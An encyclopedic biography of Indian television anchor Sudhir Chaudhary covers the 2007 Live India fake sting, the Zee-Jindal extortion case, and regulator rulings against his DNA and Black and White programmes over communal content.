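# Sudhir Chaudhary: Career of a Hindi Television News Anchor

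## How did Sudhir Chaudhary come to lead Zee News, and what was the extortion case?

Sudhir Chaudhary (born 1972) is an Indian journalist who has presented three prime-time news programmes in Hindi. He presented *Daily News and Analysis*, or *DNA*, on the private channel Zee News, which he left in 2022. He then presented *Black and White* at 9 pm on a rival channel, Aaj Tak, from July 2022 to April 2025. Since May 2025 he has presented *Decode* on DD News, the news channel of India's public broadcaster. He had worked in television news for almost two decades when he took charge of Zee News in July 2012. Within five months he was in custody, accused of extortion. The case ended years later in a settlement between the two companies involved.

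### Private news television in Hindi

Until the early 1990s, the state broadcaster, Doordarshan, had a monopoly on Indian television. Satellite and cable then allowed private companies to enter. Zee, businessman Subhash Chandra's group, started a channel in 1993 that switched to all-day news in 1998 and has been called Zee News since 1999. By 2007, India had more than 40 all-news channels, according to the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ), a press-freedom group in New York. Aaj Tak belongs to the India Today Group. BizAsia's *Sudhir Chaudhary joins Aaj Tak* quotes the staff message in which the group's vice-chairperson, Kalli Purie, welcomed Chaudhary in 2022.

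These channels earn little from subscriptions, so they depend mainly on advertising. Advertisers buy time according to the television rating point (TRP), an estimate of the audience drawn from meters in a sample of homes. A good evening rating therefore matters more to a channel than almost anything else. Most channels fill the evening with studio debates, in which an anchor moderates a panel of party spokespeople and commentators and often joins in. In the solo analysis programme, which became Chaudhary's speciality, one presenter talks to the camera for most of the hour, explains a handful of stories with graphics and filmed reports, and gives a verdict on them. With no guest to object, a mistake or a slant usually goes unanswered until somebody complains.

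Complaints can go to the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, which enforces a programme code under a 1995 law on cable television and can order a channel off the air. They can also go to the private channels' own complaints body, now the News Broadcasting and Digital Standards Authority (NBDSA), which can require an apology, have a video removed or impose a small fine, but only on its member channels. That body did not yet exist in 2007. CPJ's *Attacks on the Press 2007* (2008) reported that Indian media commentators feared the government would step in to control content because broadcasters had no effective system for regulating themselves. A case at a channel Chaudhary ran contributed most to that fear.

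### From Zee News to Live India

Chaudhary began at Zee in 1993, according to exchange4media's *Sudhir Chaudhary joins Zee News* (2012), a trade-press report. He left in 2003 to launch the Sahara group's Hindi news channel, Sahara Samay, according to Campaign India's *Zee News' CEO Sudhir Chaudhary to launch his own venture (updated)* (2022). He then became executive editor of India TV, and in March 2007 editor and chief executive of Janmat, a smaller channel that had mostly broadcast opinion and discussion. On 3 August 2007 its owners relaunched it as Live India, a 24-hour live news channel.

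Less than four weeks later, on 30 August, Live India broadcast what it presented as a hidden-camera sting. The film purported to show Uma Khurana, a mathematics teacher at a government school in Delhi, forcing a pupil into prostitution. A crowd gathered at the school, attacked Khurana and tore her clothes. The education department suspended and then dismissed her, and the police arrested her.

Within days, on 7 September, the *Hindustan Times* reported that the supposed schoolgirl was an aspiring journalist. The Delhi High Court opened proceedings on its own initiative, and Chief Justice Sharma (2007) set out the police findings in *Court On Its Own Motion vs State*. A man who had a money dispute with Khurana had planned the trap with the reporter, Prakash Singh. When Khurana refused to supply girls, Singh brought in a young woman he knew to play the pupil, and the two men filmed her with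 Khurana at a prearranged place. The police found no evidence of child prostitution and cleared Khurana. They charged the two men and the young woman with offences that included conspiracy and creating false evidence, but did not charge Chaudhary.

Chaudhary gave his own account in an agency interview that appeared on 10 September, carried by the Indian media site NewsWatch as *TV editor blasts reporter for fake sting expose* (2007). "The reporter kept me in dark and breached the trust," he said, and he called Singh a criminal. He accepted responsibility as head of the channel. He also pointed out that Singh had shot the film before joining Live India on 6 August, and asked why another channel had let a trainee attempt such a sting. He denied that the broadcast was a stunt for ratings. Asked whether he would apologise to Khurana if a court cleared her, he replied that the police had not yet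 cleared her and that "so far the sting seems half true".

On 12 September the police told the High Court that Khurana had no part in any organised racket involving schoolgirls and that part of the sting was staged. A week later the ministry ordered Live India off the air from 20 September to 20 October. When the judges closed the case that December, they warned broadcasters against fabricating stings out of a "desire to earn more and to have higher TRP rating". They also sent the ministry draft rules, one of which would have made a channel's chief editor answerable for whatever it broadcast.

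Khurana herself filed a criminal complaint accusing Chaudhary and Singh of conspiracy and alleging that they had known the broadcast would ruin her name, as reported in NewsWatch's *Khurana files defamation case against TV channel, CEO* (2007). She withdrew it the next year, telling the court that she had settled the matter "amicably" with the channel and its chief executive, according to *Fake sting operation victim withdraws defamation case against Live India*, a report on the trade site Indiantelevision. So no court ruled on what Chaudhary knew before the broadcast. By his own account, his channel aired a film it had not made, which accused a named teacher of a grave crime, and bought equipment for checking suspect tapes only afterwards.

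He kept the job for almost five more years and also ran a Marathi-language sister channel, Mi Marathi. In 2012 a new owner bought both channels, and that July Chaudhary went back to Zee News. BestMediaInfo's *Zee News appoints Sudhir Chaudhary as Business Head and Editor* (2012) reported that he replaced Satish K Singh, who had been there for more than 14 years. Chaudhary's role as business head and editor put the newsroom and the channel's revenue under one person. Barun Das, then chief executive of Zee News, presented this as an advantage, saying in afaqs!'s *Sudhir Chaudhary replaces Satish Singh at Zee News* that growth would come from "a combination of editorial and business inventiveness" and that Chaudhary fitted the plan perfectly.

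### The Jindal case

The dispute grew out of the biggest political scandal of 2012. That August, India's national auditor alleged that the government had given out coal-mining permits without competitive bidding. The German broadcaster DW put the alleged loss of public money at 26 billion euros. One beneficiary was Jindal Steel and Power Ltd (JSPL), whose chairman, Naveen Jindal, was also a member of parliament for Congress, which led the government.

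Zee News and its sister channel Zee Business ran programmes about JSPL's coal blocks from 7 to 13 September and from 24 to 26 September. Between 10 and 19 September, Chaudhary and Samir Ahluwalia, the editor of Zee Business, met JSPL officials four times, first in a Delhi coffee shop and then in a hotel lounge. *Zee-Jindal and Sudhir Chaudhary Tapes* (Bhardwaj, 2018), written for the media-watch site Newslaundry, gives the fullest reconstruction of JSPL's allegations about those meetings. By the company's account, the editors offered to stop targeting it if it signed a four-year advertising contract worth Rs 100 crore (one billion rupees, then about 19 million dollars). Of the Rs 25 crore due each year, Zee News Ltd was to receive Rs 15 crore and another company in the group Rs 10 crore.

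JSPL had recorded the meetings with a hidden camera. On 2 October the Delhi Police registered a first information report (FIR), which opens a police case and is not a finding of guilt. On 25 October Jindal played extracts from the recordings at a press conference. Rediff (2012) reported him as saying that Zee had first asked for Rs 20 crore over four years and later raised the figure to Rs 100 crore. Business Standard wrote that he went public while the police were still investigating because the channel had resumed its reports against the company on 19 October, after JSPL refused to sign.

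Zee said instead that JSPL had offered to pay, according to The Hindu's *Jindal plays CD, claims Zee editors demanded Rs. 100 crore*. Business Standard's *Jindal plays clips to show Zee 'blackmail'* reported that the broadcaster called the clips "farcical" and an attempt to deter its coverage of the coal scandal. Zee then sent a legal notice describing the evidence as doctored, according to afaqs!'s *Zee News sends defamation notice of Rs 150 crore to Jindal*. The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) noted that Zee also maintained its editors had met the company to discuss an advertising contract. Chaudhary was both an editor and the channel's business head, and such a meeting could be part of the business role. But he could hardly hold it while his channel was broadcasting accusations against the company without raising the suspicion that coverage was being traded for advertising.

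Zee's claim that the recordings were doctored is the weakest part of its defence. The police sent JSPL's recordings to the Central Forensic Science Laboratory, and the charge sheet, as Bhardwaj quotes it, gives the expert's opinion that there was "no tampering, editing, interpolation and discontinuity". That opinion concerned the full recordings, whereas the disc Jindal gave reporters held a 14-minute selection, so a complaint about selective editing could still be fair. The dates of the programmes fit JSPL's story, since the first series stopped during the talks and a second began five days after the last meeting. But the first series had started before anybody met, and it dealt with a real finding by the national auditor. What the two sides meant by their words on the tape remained open to argument. *The Upside Down Zee-Jindal Case*, a commentary in the magazine Open, remarked that the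 affair became complicated once one looked for a specific demand. S.B.S. Tyagi, a senior officer in the Delhi Police crime branch at the time, told Bhardwaj years later that the evidence of attempted extortion was "seriously clinching", but conceded that what passed at the meetings "could only be inferred".

The Broadcast Editors' Association, a body of senior television editors, suspended Chaudhary as its treasurer before any court had ruled, saying he had acted against its interests and objectives. The channels' complaints body, then called the News Broadcasting Standards Authority, heard lawyers for both companies on 31 October, according to its parent broadcasters' association (NBDA, 2012). Jindal later filed another complaint with the authority, about Zee's programmes on him during the 2014 election. The authority closed that complaint "for the present" without ruling on the merits because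 the dispute was already before several courts, Deccan Herald reported.

On 27 November 2012, after a day of questioning, police arrested Chaudhary and Ahluwalia. GIJN called the arrests the first of their kind in India. Zee's lawyer, R.K. Handoo, said they were unnecessary because both editors were cooperating and the matter was already before the High Court, according to Firstpost's *Live* (2012). The two men spent about three weeks in custody, part of it in Delhi's Tihar Jail. A court heard their bail request on 15 December and postponed its decision to the following Monday, according to headlines collected in NDTV's *Naveen Jindal Zee Sting*. It granted bail that Monday, 17 December.

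In July 2013 the police filed a charge sheet that added Subhash Chandra, the head of the Zee group, as a third accused. It cited extortion, cheating and criminal conspiracy, NDTV reported. A magistrate must accept a charge sheet before a trial can begin. The chief metropolitan magistrate declined to act on this one, citing "material lacunae", or substantial gaps, and told the police to investigate further.

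One open question was whose voices were on the recordings. Chaudhary and Ahluwalia had agreed to give voice samples, but when they reported to the police in December 2012, an officer asked them to read out the incriminating passages, and they refused. They feared that the police might swap the new recording for the disputed one, according to the Delhi District Court's *Sudhir Chaudhary vs State* (2014). The court ordered the forensic laboratory to write a text mixing neutral sentences with some from the tape, and the High Court upheld that order. On 29 July 2016, in the Supreme Court's *Sudhir Chaudhary Etc. Etc. vs State (Nct Of Delhi)*, Justice Chandrachud (2016) allowed the text to contain words from the disputed conversation, which the laboratory needed for its comparison, but none of its sentences. The litigation over the samples had lasted three and a half years and did not decide whether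 the two men had committed a crime.

The two companies had about 38 cases against each other when they settled on 13 July 2018. They signed a memorandum of understanding after a meeting between Jindal and Chandra that exchange4media's *Naveen Jindal Withdraws Legal Case Against Zee* (2018) described as a truce. Jindal blamed the dispute on "miscommunication". Newslaundry's *Sudhir Chaudhary tapes* (2018) reported that Chaudhary wrote that "truth prevailed" and that his innocence was proven. The settlement proves neither his innocence nor his guilt. When Bhardwaj asked JSPL whether its allegations had been false, the company did not say they were, and replied that revisiting a resolved matter was "meaningless at this juncture".

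The two companies could not close the criminal case themselves. In India, the police must file a closure report that a magistrate accepts, or a High Court must quash the case. On the day of the settlement, JSPL asked the Delhi Police to "file a closure report", according to LatestLY, an Indian news site. The FIR was still open when Bhardwaj wrote a few days later, and it is unclear when, or by what order, the case formally ended. The known rulings include no conviction or acquittal.

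Critics have since overstated Chaudhary's time in jail. In March 2025 the opposition politician Sagarika Ghose, attacking his new contract with the public broadcaster, told the upper house of parliament that he had faced "two jail terms", NewsDrum reported. Court papers and press reports from the time document only the three weeks he spent in custody in late 2012, which were pre-trial detention, not a sentence. In the Live India affair of 2007, police jailed the reporter, while Chaudhary kept his job.

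## What was DNA, and why did it draw both viewers and complaints?

After his release on bail in December 2012, Chaudhary returned to Zee News, where he presented *DNA* until the summer of 2022. By 2020 the programme ran from 9 to 10:30 pm, Monday to Saturday, according to Zee News. Chaudhary used it to argue his own reading of the news at length. Many of the complaints were about this format, since nobody in the studio could contradict him.

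### One presenter, no panel

*DNA* was a solo analysis programme. Each topic had its own title, often describing the segment as a "DNA test" or *vishleshan* (analysis) of the subject. Chaudhary supported his argument with graphics, documents and short recorded interviews. He asked viewers questions during segments and ended one in April 2020 by saying that they would by now have understood his point. exchange4media's *Happy birthday Sudhir Chaudhary*, an admiring trade-press profile, credits the format with "simplifying complex national and international developments for a mass audience".

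In 2016, after the government withdrew the Rs 500 and Rs 1,000 notes, *DNA* told viewers that every new Rs 2,000 note contained a chip that made it traceable. The Reserve Bank of India, which issues the notes, said this was false, according to the Media Ownership Monitor, a research project on who controls the press.

### Audience, award and promotion

*DNA* was already popular by 2014. A Zee press release, carried by afaqs! as *Being No. 1 is in our DNA* (2014), cited data from the ratings company TAM showing that, in one week that June, *DNA* led Hindi news on weekdays between 9 and 10 pm among viewers aged 15 and over. In March 2020 Zee News claimed that the programme had ranked first for 250 weeks in a row and had about 5 crore (50 million) viewers a month and 2 crore a week. The Media Ownership Monitor cites figures from the Broadcast Audience Research Council (BARC), the industry's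 ratings body, that rank the channel as a whole second to Aaj Tak in the first week of 2019, though a programme can lead its hour even when its channel ranks second overall.

Chaudhary did his best-known interview in January 2013, less than three weeks after he left jail. He spoke to the friend of a young woman who had died after a gang rape on a Delhi bus on 16 December 2012. The attackers had also beaten the friend. Until then, the public had learned about the case mainly from the police and the hospitals. The friend said on Zee News that passers-by had left the two of them lying by the road, and that police officers had argued over which station was responsible before taking them to hospital. The police denied any delay. The interview won Chaudhary a Ramnath Goenka award, one of Indian journalism's main prizes, in the Hindi broadcast category for 2013.

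By September 2018, Chaudhary was editor-in-chief of both Zee News and WION, the group's English-language international channel. In August 2019, Zee Media sorted its channels into three clusters and made him chief executive of the first. He came to run Zee News, WION, Zee Business and the Marathi channel Zee 24 Taas. He now held both editorial and business power over several channels, the same combination that had made his meetings with Jindal's company so awkward in 2012.

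Zee's owner, Subhash Chandra, had meanwhile entered the upper house of parliament with the help of the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), which has governed India since 2014. Critics count Zee News among the "godi media" ("lapdog media"), meaning outlets they consider subservient to the government. When exchange4media asked Chaudhary which three factors had worked in the channel's favour, in *We are trying to restore the respect and glory of TV news* (2018), he named honesty first: "All our news reports, including my show, are shown with full honesty."

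### The plagiarism claim against Mahua Moitra

On 25 June 2019 Mahua Moitra, a new member of parliament for the opposition Trinamool Congress, gave a speech that listed seven signs of "a danger of fascism rising in India". The signs came from a longer list on a poster once sold at a Holocaust museum in the United States.

On 4 July Chaudhary told *DNA* viewers that Moitra had plagiarised the speech from a 2017 *Washington Monthly* article about American politics, according to Newslaundry's *TMC MP Mahua Moitra files criminal defamation case against Sudhir Chaudhary* (2019). On Twitter he accused her of taking the words "directly from the article" and posted a copy of it. But the copy showed that Martin Longman, who wrote the article, had taken his own list from the same poster, according to The Quint's *Mahua Moitra*. Longman wrote that Moitra was being "falsely accused of plagiarising me".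 Moitra later testified that she had "specifically mentioned and attributed" the poster in her speech, the legal news site Bar and Bench reported. Because Moitra and Longman had both drawn on the poster, their shared wording was no evidence that she had copied him.

Both sides then went to the criminal courts. Defamation is a crime in India. A magistrate first hears only the complainant's side and, if there are sufficient grounds to proceed, summons the accused without deciding guilt. Moitra filed her complaint on 15 July and also submitted a motion accusing Chaudhary of breaching parliamentary privilege. Four days later, Zee Media filed a complaint against Moitra over "several frivolous, false, malicious and derogatory statements" about the company.

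Chaudhary answered Moitra's complaint by accusing her of perjury, alleging that she had concealed relevant facts. He then asked a higher court to halt her case because the magistrate had not heard that argument. The court did so on 25 September, and another magistrate summoned Moitra in Zee's case the same day. NDTV's *Mahua Moitra Summoned In Defamation Case By TV Channel, Complaint Stayed* reported both decisions. On 17 October the Delhi High Court lifted the stay, after Moitra argued that it was premature because the magistrate had not yet decided whether to summon anyone. The magistrate then ordered Chaudhary to appear on 29 January 2020, The Hindu reported. Neither case has a known verdict.

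### "Land jihad": one episode from opening to conclusion

The main topic on 11 March 2020 was a "DNA test" of the "Islamisation" of land in Jammu, the mostly Hindu south of the then newly reorganised territory of Jammu and Kashmir. Citizens for Justice and Peace (CJP), a human-rights trust, complained to the private channels' regulator. NBDSA's *Order No. 111 (2021)* (2021) sets out the complaint and Zee's reply, which largely agree on what Chaudhary broadcast.

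He opened with the thesis. "Love jihad" is a conspiracy theory in which Muslim men marry women of other faiths to convert them. Just as India had love jihad, Chaudhary said, it now had *zameen jihad*, or land jihad. (Jihad is an Islamic term for struggle, which can include holy war.)

His evidence was the Roshni Act, a 2001 state law that let people occupying public land become its owners. Its official purpose was to raise money for power projects. Chaudhary told viewers that 25,000 people in Jammu had obtained land under it and that 90% of them were Muslims. He added population figures and statements by Indian leaders from the time of Partition in 1947, and asked whether the law was a plot to turn a Hindu-majority area into a Muslim-majority one. By Zee's account, the programme also drew on interviews with a lawyer who had challenged the law in court, a commentator on Kashmir, a former state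 police chief and the writer Tarek Fatah. All four supported the thesis, whereas a panel discussion might have included someone who disagreed.

Chaudhary then presented the chart, which divided jihad into a "hard" kind, including population, love, land and education jihad, and a "soft" kind, including economic, history, media and film jihad. According to CJP, history jihad covered the glorification of the Mughals, the Muslim dynasty that once ruled much of India, and land jihad covered the building of mosques, religious schools and graveyards on seized land. Chaudhary spent about five minutes on the chart, according to the fact-checking site Alt News, and told viewers he was reading it out "so that you can understand what the conspiracy is".

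Zee said Chaudhary had told viewers that the chart concerned only people who wanted to destroy the country, and that the channel was secular and opposed no religion. He concluded that the state government had treated Hindus unequally, and that the law was therefore anti-secular and against the national interest. He also urged viewers to tweet with the hashtag #ZameenJihad.

Part of this had a solid basis. In 2014 the national auditor found that the state had transferred 348,160 kanals (a kanal is about an eighth of an acre), 340,091 of them free of charge as agricultural land, and called the free transfers illegal. Weeks before the broadcast, the High Court had described a "shocking state of affairs". But the findings Zee quoted were about lost money and broken rules, not the religion of the new owners, for which Zee relied on a list of beneficiaries it said it had obtained. Even an accurate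 list would show only who had been occupying the land, not why the legislature had passed the law.

CJP's attempt to correct the programme was also shaky. It accepted the figures for 2001, when Muslims were 30.69% of the population, but objected that their share in Jammu district had fallen to 7.03% by the 2011 census. Such a steep fall in ten years is implausible, so the first figure probably covers the whole Jammu region and the second only the district. If so, the comparison does not prove *DNA* wrong.

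The chart had no such basis. Media Manipulation Casebook's *Misinfographic*, a 2021 case study, traced it to an image posted on 31 July 2015 by a Facebook page called "Boycott Halal in India". Its original author is unknown. The image circulated on blogs and Twitter for years before *DNA* showed a Hindi version, and the study concluded that prejudice and the news cycle had probably spread it, rather than a campaign directed by a single group. The study covered only this image and did not measure how often *DNA* dealt with such themes. Rajdeep Sardesai was among those who condemned the broadcast, calling the channel's output "unspeakable communal HATE". He was then consulting editor at India Today, the group Chaudhary joined two years later.

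Chaudhary returned to the subject the next evening. According to Zee, he told viewers that most Indian Muslims were peace-loving and had nothing to do with jihad.

In Kerala, a leader of the Communist Party of India's youth wing complained to the Kozhikode police, who opened a case under section 295A of the penal code, which covers deliberate and malicious acts intended to outrage religious feelings. Onmanorama (2020) dates the case to 24 March, while The Quint and The Wire date the first information report (FIR) to 7 May. An officer told The News Minute that the city's police commissioner had taken legal advice before forwarding the complaint, which may explain the gap. Chaudhary published the FIR on 7 May and called it "my Pulitzer Prize for reporting the truth". A BJP spokesperson called the case an attack on press freedom. The pandemic lockdown delayed the investigation, and its outcome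 is unknown.

In July 2020 the regulator took the provisional view that the episode was divisive in tone and targeted a community. Zee's lawyers then objected that viewers must complain to a channel within seven days of a broadcast, and CJP had taken 13. CJP blamed the pandemic and the need to consult its trustees. In November 2021 the regulator decided that its rules gave it no power to excuse a delay at that stage, and dismissed the complaint without confirming or withdrawing its provisional criticism.

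### The Tablighi Jamaat broadcasts

The next dispute did produce a ruling. In March 2020, as the coronavirus was spreading, the Tablighi Jamaat, a Muslim missionary movement, held a large gathering at its headquarters in the Nizamuddin area of Delhi. Many who attended became infected. The authorities evacuated the building on 29 and 30 March, and *DNA* began covering the story immediately.

On 31 March Chaudhary said Nizamuddin was one of the "areas in every city where the police are scared to go", as Newslaundry's *Coronavirus and Nizamuddin* (2020) translates his words. He compared it with Shaheen Bagh, a Delhi neighbourhood where protesters, many of them Muslim women, had blocked a road for months to oppose a new citizenship law. The next day he called Jamaat members "time bombs". He said they might have killed 10 or 20 people with a gun or a real bomb, but each of them could kill thousands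 with the virus. He asked viewers whether they would call such people friends or enemies of the country. On 3 April he said that those who did not support the country's fight against the virus were traitors.

Utkarsh Mishra, a lawyer, complained on behalf of a group of activists, parents and academics. He accepted that the gathering's leaders had been criminally negligent, but objected that Chaudhary had portrayed their negligence as deliberate and used it to accuse a whole religion, while passing over larger gatherings held by others. At least one of Mishra's examples is weaker than he suggested. He interpreted a remark of 30 March as an accusation against Muslims because it said that crores of people were knowingly running towards the virus, but the quoted words don't mention any religion.

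Zee's reply dealt mainly with the gathering. It said that Delhi had limited events to 50 people on 16 March, yet more than 3,000 took part at Nizamuddin after that. It added that 441 of the 1,548 people evacuated had symptoms, and that the health ministry had linked 30% of India's cases to the Jamaat. Zee also said it had covered breaches by others, including Sikh pilgrims and a former chief minister of Karnataka, and that the comparison with Shaheen Bagh referred only to people who refused to disperse. It relied on documents published by WikiLeaks for a report alleging links between the Jamaat and Al Qaeda.

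It went too far in insisting that none of its reporting was false. Three months earlier, the government of Arunachal Pradesh, a north-eastern state, had publicly corrected a Zee News report of 11 cases there linked to the gathering, according to Newslaundry's *Tablighi Jamaat fake news saga continues* (2020). Nothing shows that the Zee News report ran on *DNA*.

NBSA's *Order No. 94 (2021)*, issued on 16 June 2021 under the regulator's earlier name, upheld the complaint. At the hearing, the authority had pointed out that Chaudhary presented the programme alone, with "no panelists to obtain another view point". On 5 April he had said that after 70 years "these people" had become used to appeasement and spread poison in the name of religion. The authority asked who "these people" were and how anyone could attribute 70 years of the country's history to the Tablighi Jamaat. Zee's defence was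 flawed because figures about one gathering could support criticism of its organisers, but not a charge that covered the decades before it.

The authority accepted that an anchor may express opinions, but said they must be objective, rational and backed by some evidence. It found that Chaudhary had given the story a "communal color by targeting one particular community" and so had broken its rules on impartiality and religious harmony. It did not rule on whether particular claims, such as the alleged Al Qaeda link, were true.

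The penalty was mild. The authority did not fine Zee News, but ordered it to remove the videos and broadcast an apology. The authority wrote the apology, which said the channel had not meant to portray any community in a poor light. News18 Kannada, which had also covered the Jamaat, had to apologise and pay Rs 1 lakh (100,000 rupees), The Quint reported. It is unclear whether Zee broadcast its apology. The order came more than a year after the programmes, too late to affect how viewers saw the first weeks of the epidemic.

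### Leaving Zee

Chaudhary stopped appearing on *DNA* in the last week of June 2022. A presenter from a sister channel replaced him, and by Wednesday his picture was gone from the programme's logo. His resignation became public on Friday, 1 July.

Newslaundry's *After a decade, Sudhir Chaudhary 'moving on' from Zee Media* quotes Chaudhary's letter to Subhash Chandra, in which he wrote that he wanted to "start my own enterprise" and hoped it would make Chandra proud. Zee told staff it had accepted the resignation "with heavy heart". Chandra said he had tried to persuade Chaudhary to stay but did not want to stand in the way of a venture built on Chaudhary's fan following.

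Unnamed Zee sources gave a less friendly account in Newslaundry's *Why did Sudhir Chaudhary leave Zee?* (2022), saying Chandra had been trying to sideline Chaudhary for months. A former senior editor told Newslaundry, "Sudhir had become Zee News. The chairman didn't like this." The sources also described a power struggle between Chaudhary and Rajnish Ahuja, an editor whom Zee had hired from a rival channel in September 2021. That same month, Chandra complained in an email to employees that people at Zee had the "wrong habit to know individuals rather than the brand".

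The same person suggested a political motive. Chandra had just lost his seat in the upper house despite BJP backing, and some bulletins had since become more neutral, reportedly against Chaudhary's wishes. Chaudhary's last *DNA* covered the cost of keeping a group of rebel state legislators in Assam during a revolt that brought the BJP back to power in Maharashtra. The claims about motive are second-hand, but Chandra's email lends some support to the idea of a rivalry between the anchor and the brand. Chaudhary's own explanation did not hold for long, because less than two weeks later Aaj Tak announced that he was joining the channel.

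Zee News's ratings fell sharply around the time he left. From 18 to 24 June, while Chaudhary was still presenting *DNA*, the channel had a 16.9% share, the largest in the BARC figures that Newslaundry (2022) analysed. From 17 to 23 September, its share was 6.5%. Comparing two single weeks is rough, and *DNA* took up only nine hours of the week, so losing its presenter may not explain the whole fall. Zee then withdrew from the ratings system.

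## What changed when Chaudhary moved to Aaj Tak?

Chaudhary joined Aaj Tak as consulting editor in July 2022. The job was much narrower than running Zee's channels. He presented one programme, which Kalli Purie told staff would be "under the supervision of News Director Supriya Prasad", according to Chacko in *Sudhir Chaudhary's new show on Aaj Tak*.

### The launch of *Black and White*

Aaj Tak promoted the programme before revealing its name. The channel's picture briefly turned black and white at times during the day, and trailers showed Chaudhary at a piano, on a zebra crossing and on a chess board. The first 1,000 people to guess the name would win Rs 1,000 each. Chaudhary also asked viewers for ideas under the hashtag #AskSudhir. Chacko reported more than 3.5 lakh (350,000) WhatsApp messages in response, while exchange4media reported more than 3 lakh. Neither gave a source, but the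 numbers presumably came from the channel.

The first episode aired at 9 pm on Tuesday, 19 July 2022. exchange4media's *Black & White* (2022) reported that 1.4 lakh people watched simultaneously on YouTube and that the episode had 1.6 million views when the report appeared two days later. It gave no source for these figures either, but YouTube displays such counts publicly. They show that Chaudhary's following moved with him to Aaj Tak, but they don't measure the television audience.

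The claim about the television audience is harder to check. BW Marketing World's *AI Newsreader Sana To Join Sudhir Chaudhary's Show On Aaj Tak* reported in March 2023 that *Black and White* had led the weekday 9 pm slot in "Week 46", presumably mid-November 2022, but did not name the ratings company or give the rating. Zee News had withdrawn from the ratings system in autumn 2022, so the comparison may have left out *DNA*, the channel's rival show in the same slot.

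Chaudhary changed little about the format. Citizens for Justice and Peace's *CJP writes to NBDSA over Aaj Tak’s ‘Mazaar Jihad’ show* (2023) describes *Black and White* as a monologue on current affairs. He still called his segments analysis and gave viewers a hashtag to tweet. In one early episode he told them they had heard plenty of breaking news and would now get a "breaking analysis".

### Six episodes before the regulator

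The complaints also continued. Between November 2023 and May 2026, NBDSA issued decisions on at least six episodes of *Black and White* that Chaudhary had presented. Four dealt with Muslims or Muslim places of worship.

The earliest was about garba, a dance that Hindus perform during the autumn festival of Navratri. In 2022 some organisers barred young Muslim men from their events. Chaudhary asked why Muslim youths went, and why only boys did, according to SabrangIndia's *CJP has filed a complaint in the NBDSA urging action*. He also told viewers that Aaj Tak's team had visited the venues and found Muslim boys befriending Hindu girls. CJP asked whether he had data on how many Muslim girls attended. It wrote to the channel on 6 October and, when it got no reply, went to NBDSA on 20 October.

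NBDSA decided the case on 3 November 2023. SabrangIndia's *CJP Impact! NBDSA orders AAJ TAK’s Sudhir Chaudhary show to be pulled* reported that the authority objected because the programme treated the intentions of all Muslims at such events as suspect, without any study to support this. The authority found that the programme had breached its guidelines against giving a communal colour to reports on crime, riots and rumours. It warned Aaj Tak and told the channel to remove the video within seven days. SabrangIndia is close to CJP, but the reasoning it reports is sound, because even if the team had seen friendships forming, that would not show why anybody had come.

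The episode of 31 March 2023 raised a similar issue of generalising from particular cases to a whole community. Violence had broken out in several states around Ram Navami, the festival of the god Ram's birth, which fell the day before. Chaudhary reported the violence and argued that parts of India were becoming "Muslim areas". Captions read, in translation, "Today Muslim areas, tomorrow Muslim India" and "Have you ever heard of a Sikh or Parsi area?" Indrajeet Ghorpade, who complained about the episode, replied that neighbourhoods named after Hindus, Jains and Parsis were easy to find on a map, and that some Hindu areas shut out Muslims and Dalits, the castes once treated as untouchable.

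NBDSA's *Order No. 177(2024)* (2024) sets out Aaj Tak's defence. The channel said the phrase "Muslim areas" came from Mamata Banerjee, chief minister of West Bengal, who had advised people to avoid celebrating the festival in and around them. It said Chaudhary had condemned such labels as contrary to secularism and had admitted that Hindu areas sometimes kept others out too. It added that the captions were only questions and appeared for a few seconds. Aaj Tak also had a good answer to Ghorpade's charge that Chaudhary had ignored the burning of a madrasa, a Muslim religious school, in Bihar. The fire had happened on the day of the broadcast, and major national media had not yet reported it.

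But the transcripts Aaj Tak submitted contradict other parts of its defence. The channel told NBDSA that the programme never claimed there was a plan to divide India into lakhs of pieces. In the transcript, Chaudhary speaks of a very large and dangerous conspiracy to break the country into "not one or two but lakhs" of pieces. Aaj Tak also denied that he had said there were no Muslims in India before 1206, when the Delhi Sultanate began, saying he had only called their number negligible. He did call it negligible, but then said there were no Muslims at all, while a caption put their number at about four lakh.

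NBDSA held on 28 February 2024 that the episode would have been unobjectionable if Chaudhary had discussed only the violence, but that he had generalised the acts of "a few miscreants" to target a community. This broke several rules, including one that forbids anchors from making derogatory statements about communities. NBDSA warned Aaj Tak and ordered it to remove the video. The order refers only to "the anchor", but Madhyamam's *Aaj Tak ordered to take down fictional video targeting Rahul Gandhi* names Chaudhary as the presenter.

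On 6 April 2023, less than a week after the Ram Navami episode, Chaudhary covered *mazaars*, shrines built over the graves of Muslim saints, on government land in the northern state of Uttarakhand. He said the authorities had demolished and inspected some of them and found no human remains in most of the graves. People built a fake grave, called it a shrine and gradually settled around it, he said, and "that is why we are calling it Mazaar jihad". He asked viewers to tweet the phrase and to report suspicious shrines near them to the police. He also said that he opposed no religion and that genuine shrines should stay.

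Citizens for Justice and Peace's *Complaint against Aaj Tak for airing ‘Black and White’ show* (2023) objected to the label, the appeal to viewers and the lack of an official source for the claim about empty graves. Aaj Tak replied that Uttarakhand's chief minister had already used the phrase, that the hashtag only helped people find posts on the subject, and that its desk had checked the claim about the graves with government sources. CJP also cited a state forest department survey, reported by the *Times of India* on 19 April, that found at least 300 unauthorised temples and ashrams in the forests, compared with just over 35 illegal shrines and mosques.

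CJP's claim that the survey completely debunked the programme goes too far. The survey came out after the broadcast, confirmed that illegal shrines existed and did not show whether any graves were empty. But it did undermine the idea that building on forest land was a specifically Muslim practice, let alone a jihad. NBDSA similarly considered illegal building a valid subject, but The Wire quoted it as saying that the term "gave a totally different dimension" to it. It advised Aaj Tak not to use the term again and did not order the video's removal.

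Two of the six episodes were mainly about politicians. On 24 March 2023 Chaudhary discussed the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, whom a court in Surat had just convicted of defamation. To illustrate the argument that others had gone unpunished, the programme played a short fictional film in which police catch a robber with the loot. The robber says they should be arresting bigger criminals such as Nirav Modi, a jeweller accused of bank fraud. The president of the Indian Youth Congress complained that the film presented Gandhi as a robber.

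Aaj Tak relied on a disclaimer, which said that the story was imaginary and "should not be connected with anyone". The channel argued that the film merely explained negative equality, the legal idea that one person's escape from the law does not entitle another to escape too. The disclaimer was hard to accept, because the caption asked whether listing other people's crimes would lessen Rahul Gandhi's. NBDSA's *Order No. 180 (2024)* (2024) found no defamation and no breach of the authority's code, but it called the film "not in good taste" and required Aaj Tak to remove it.

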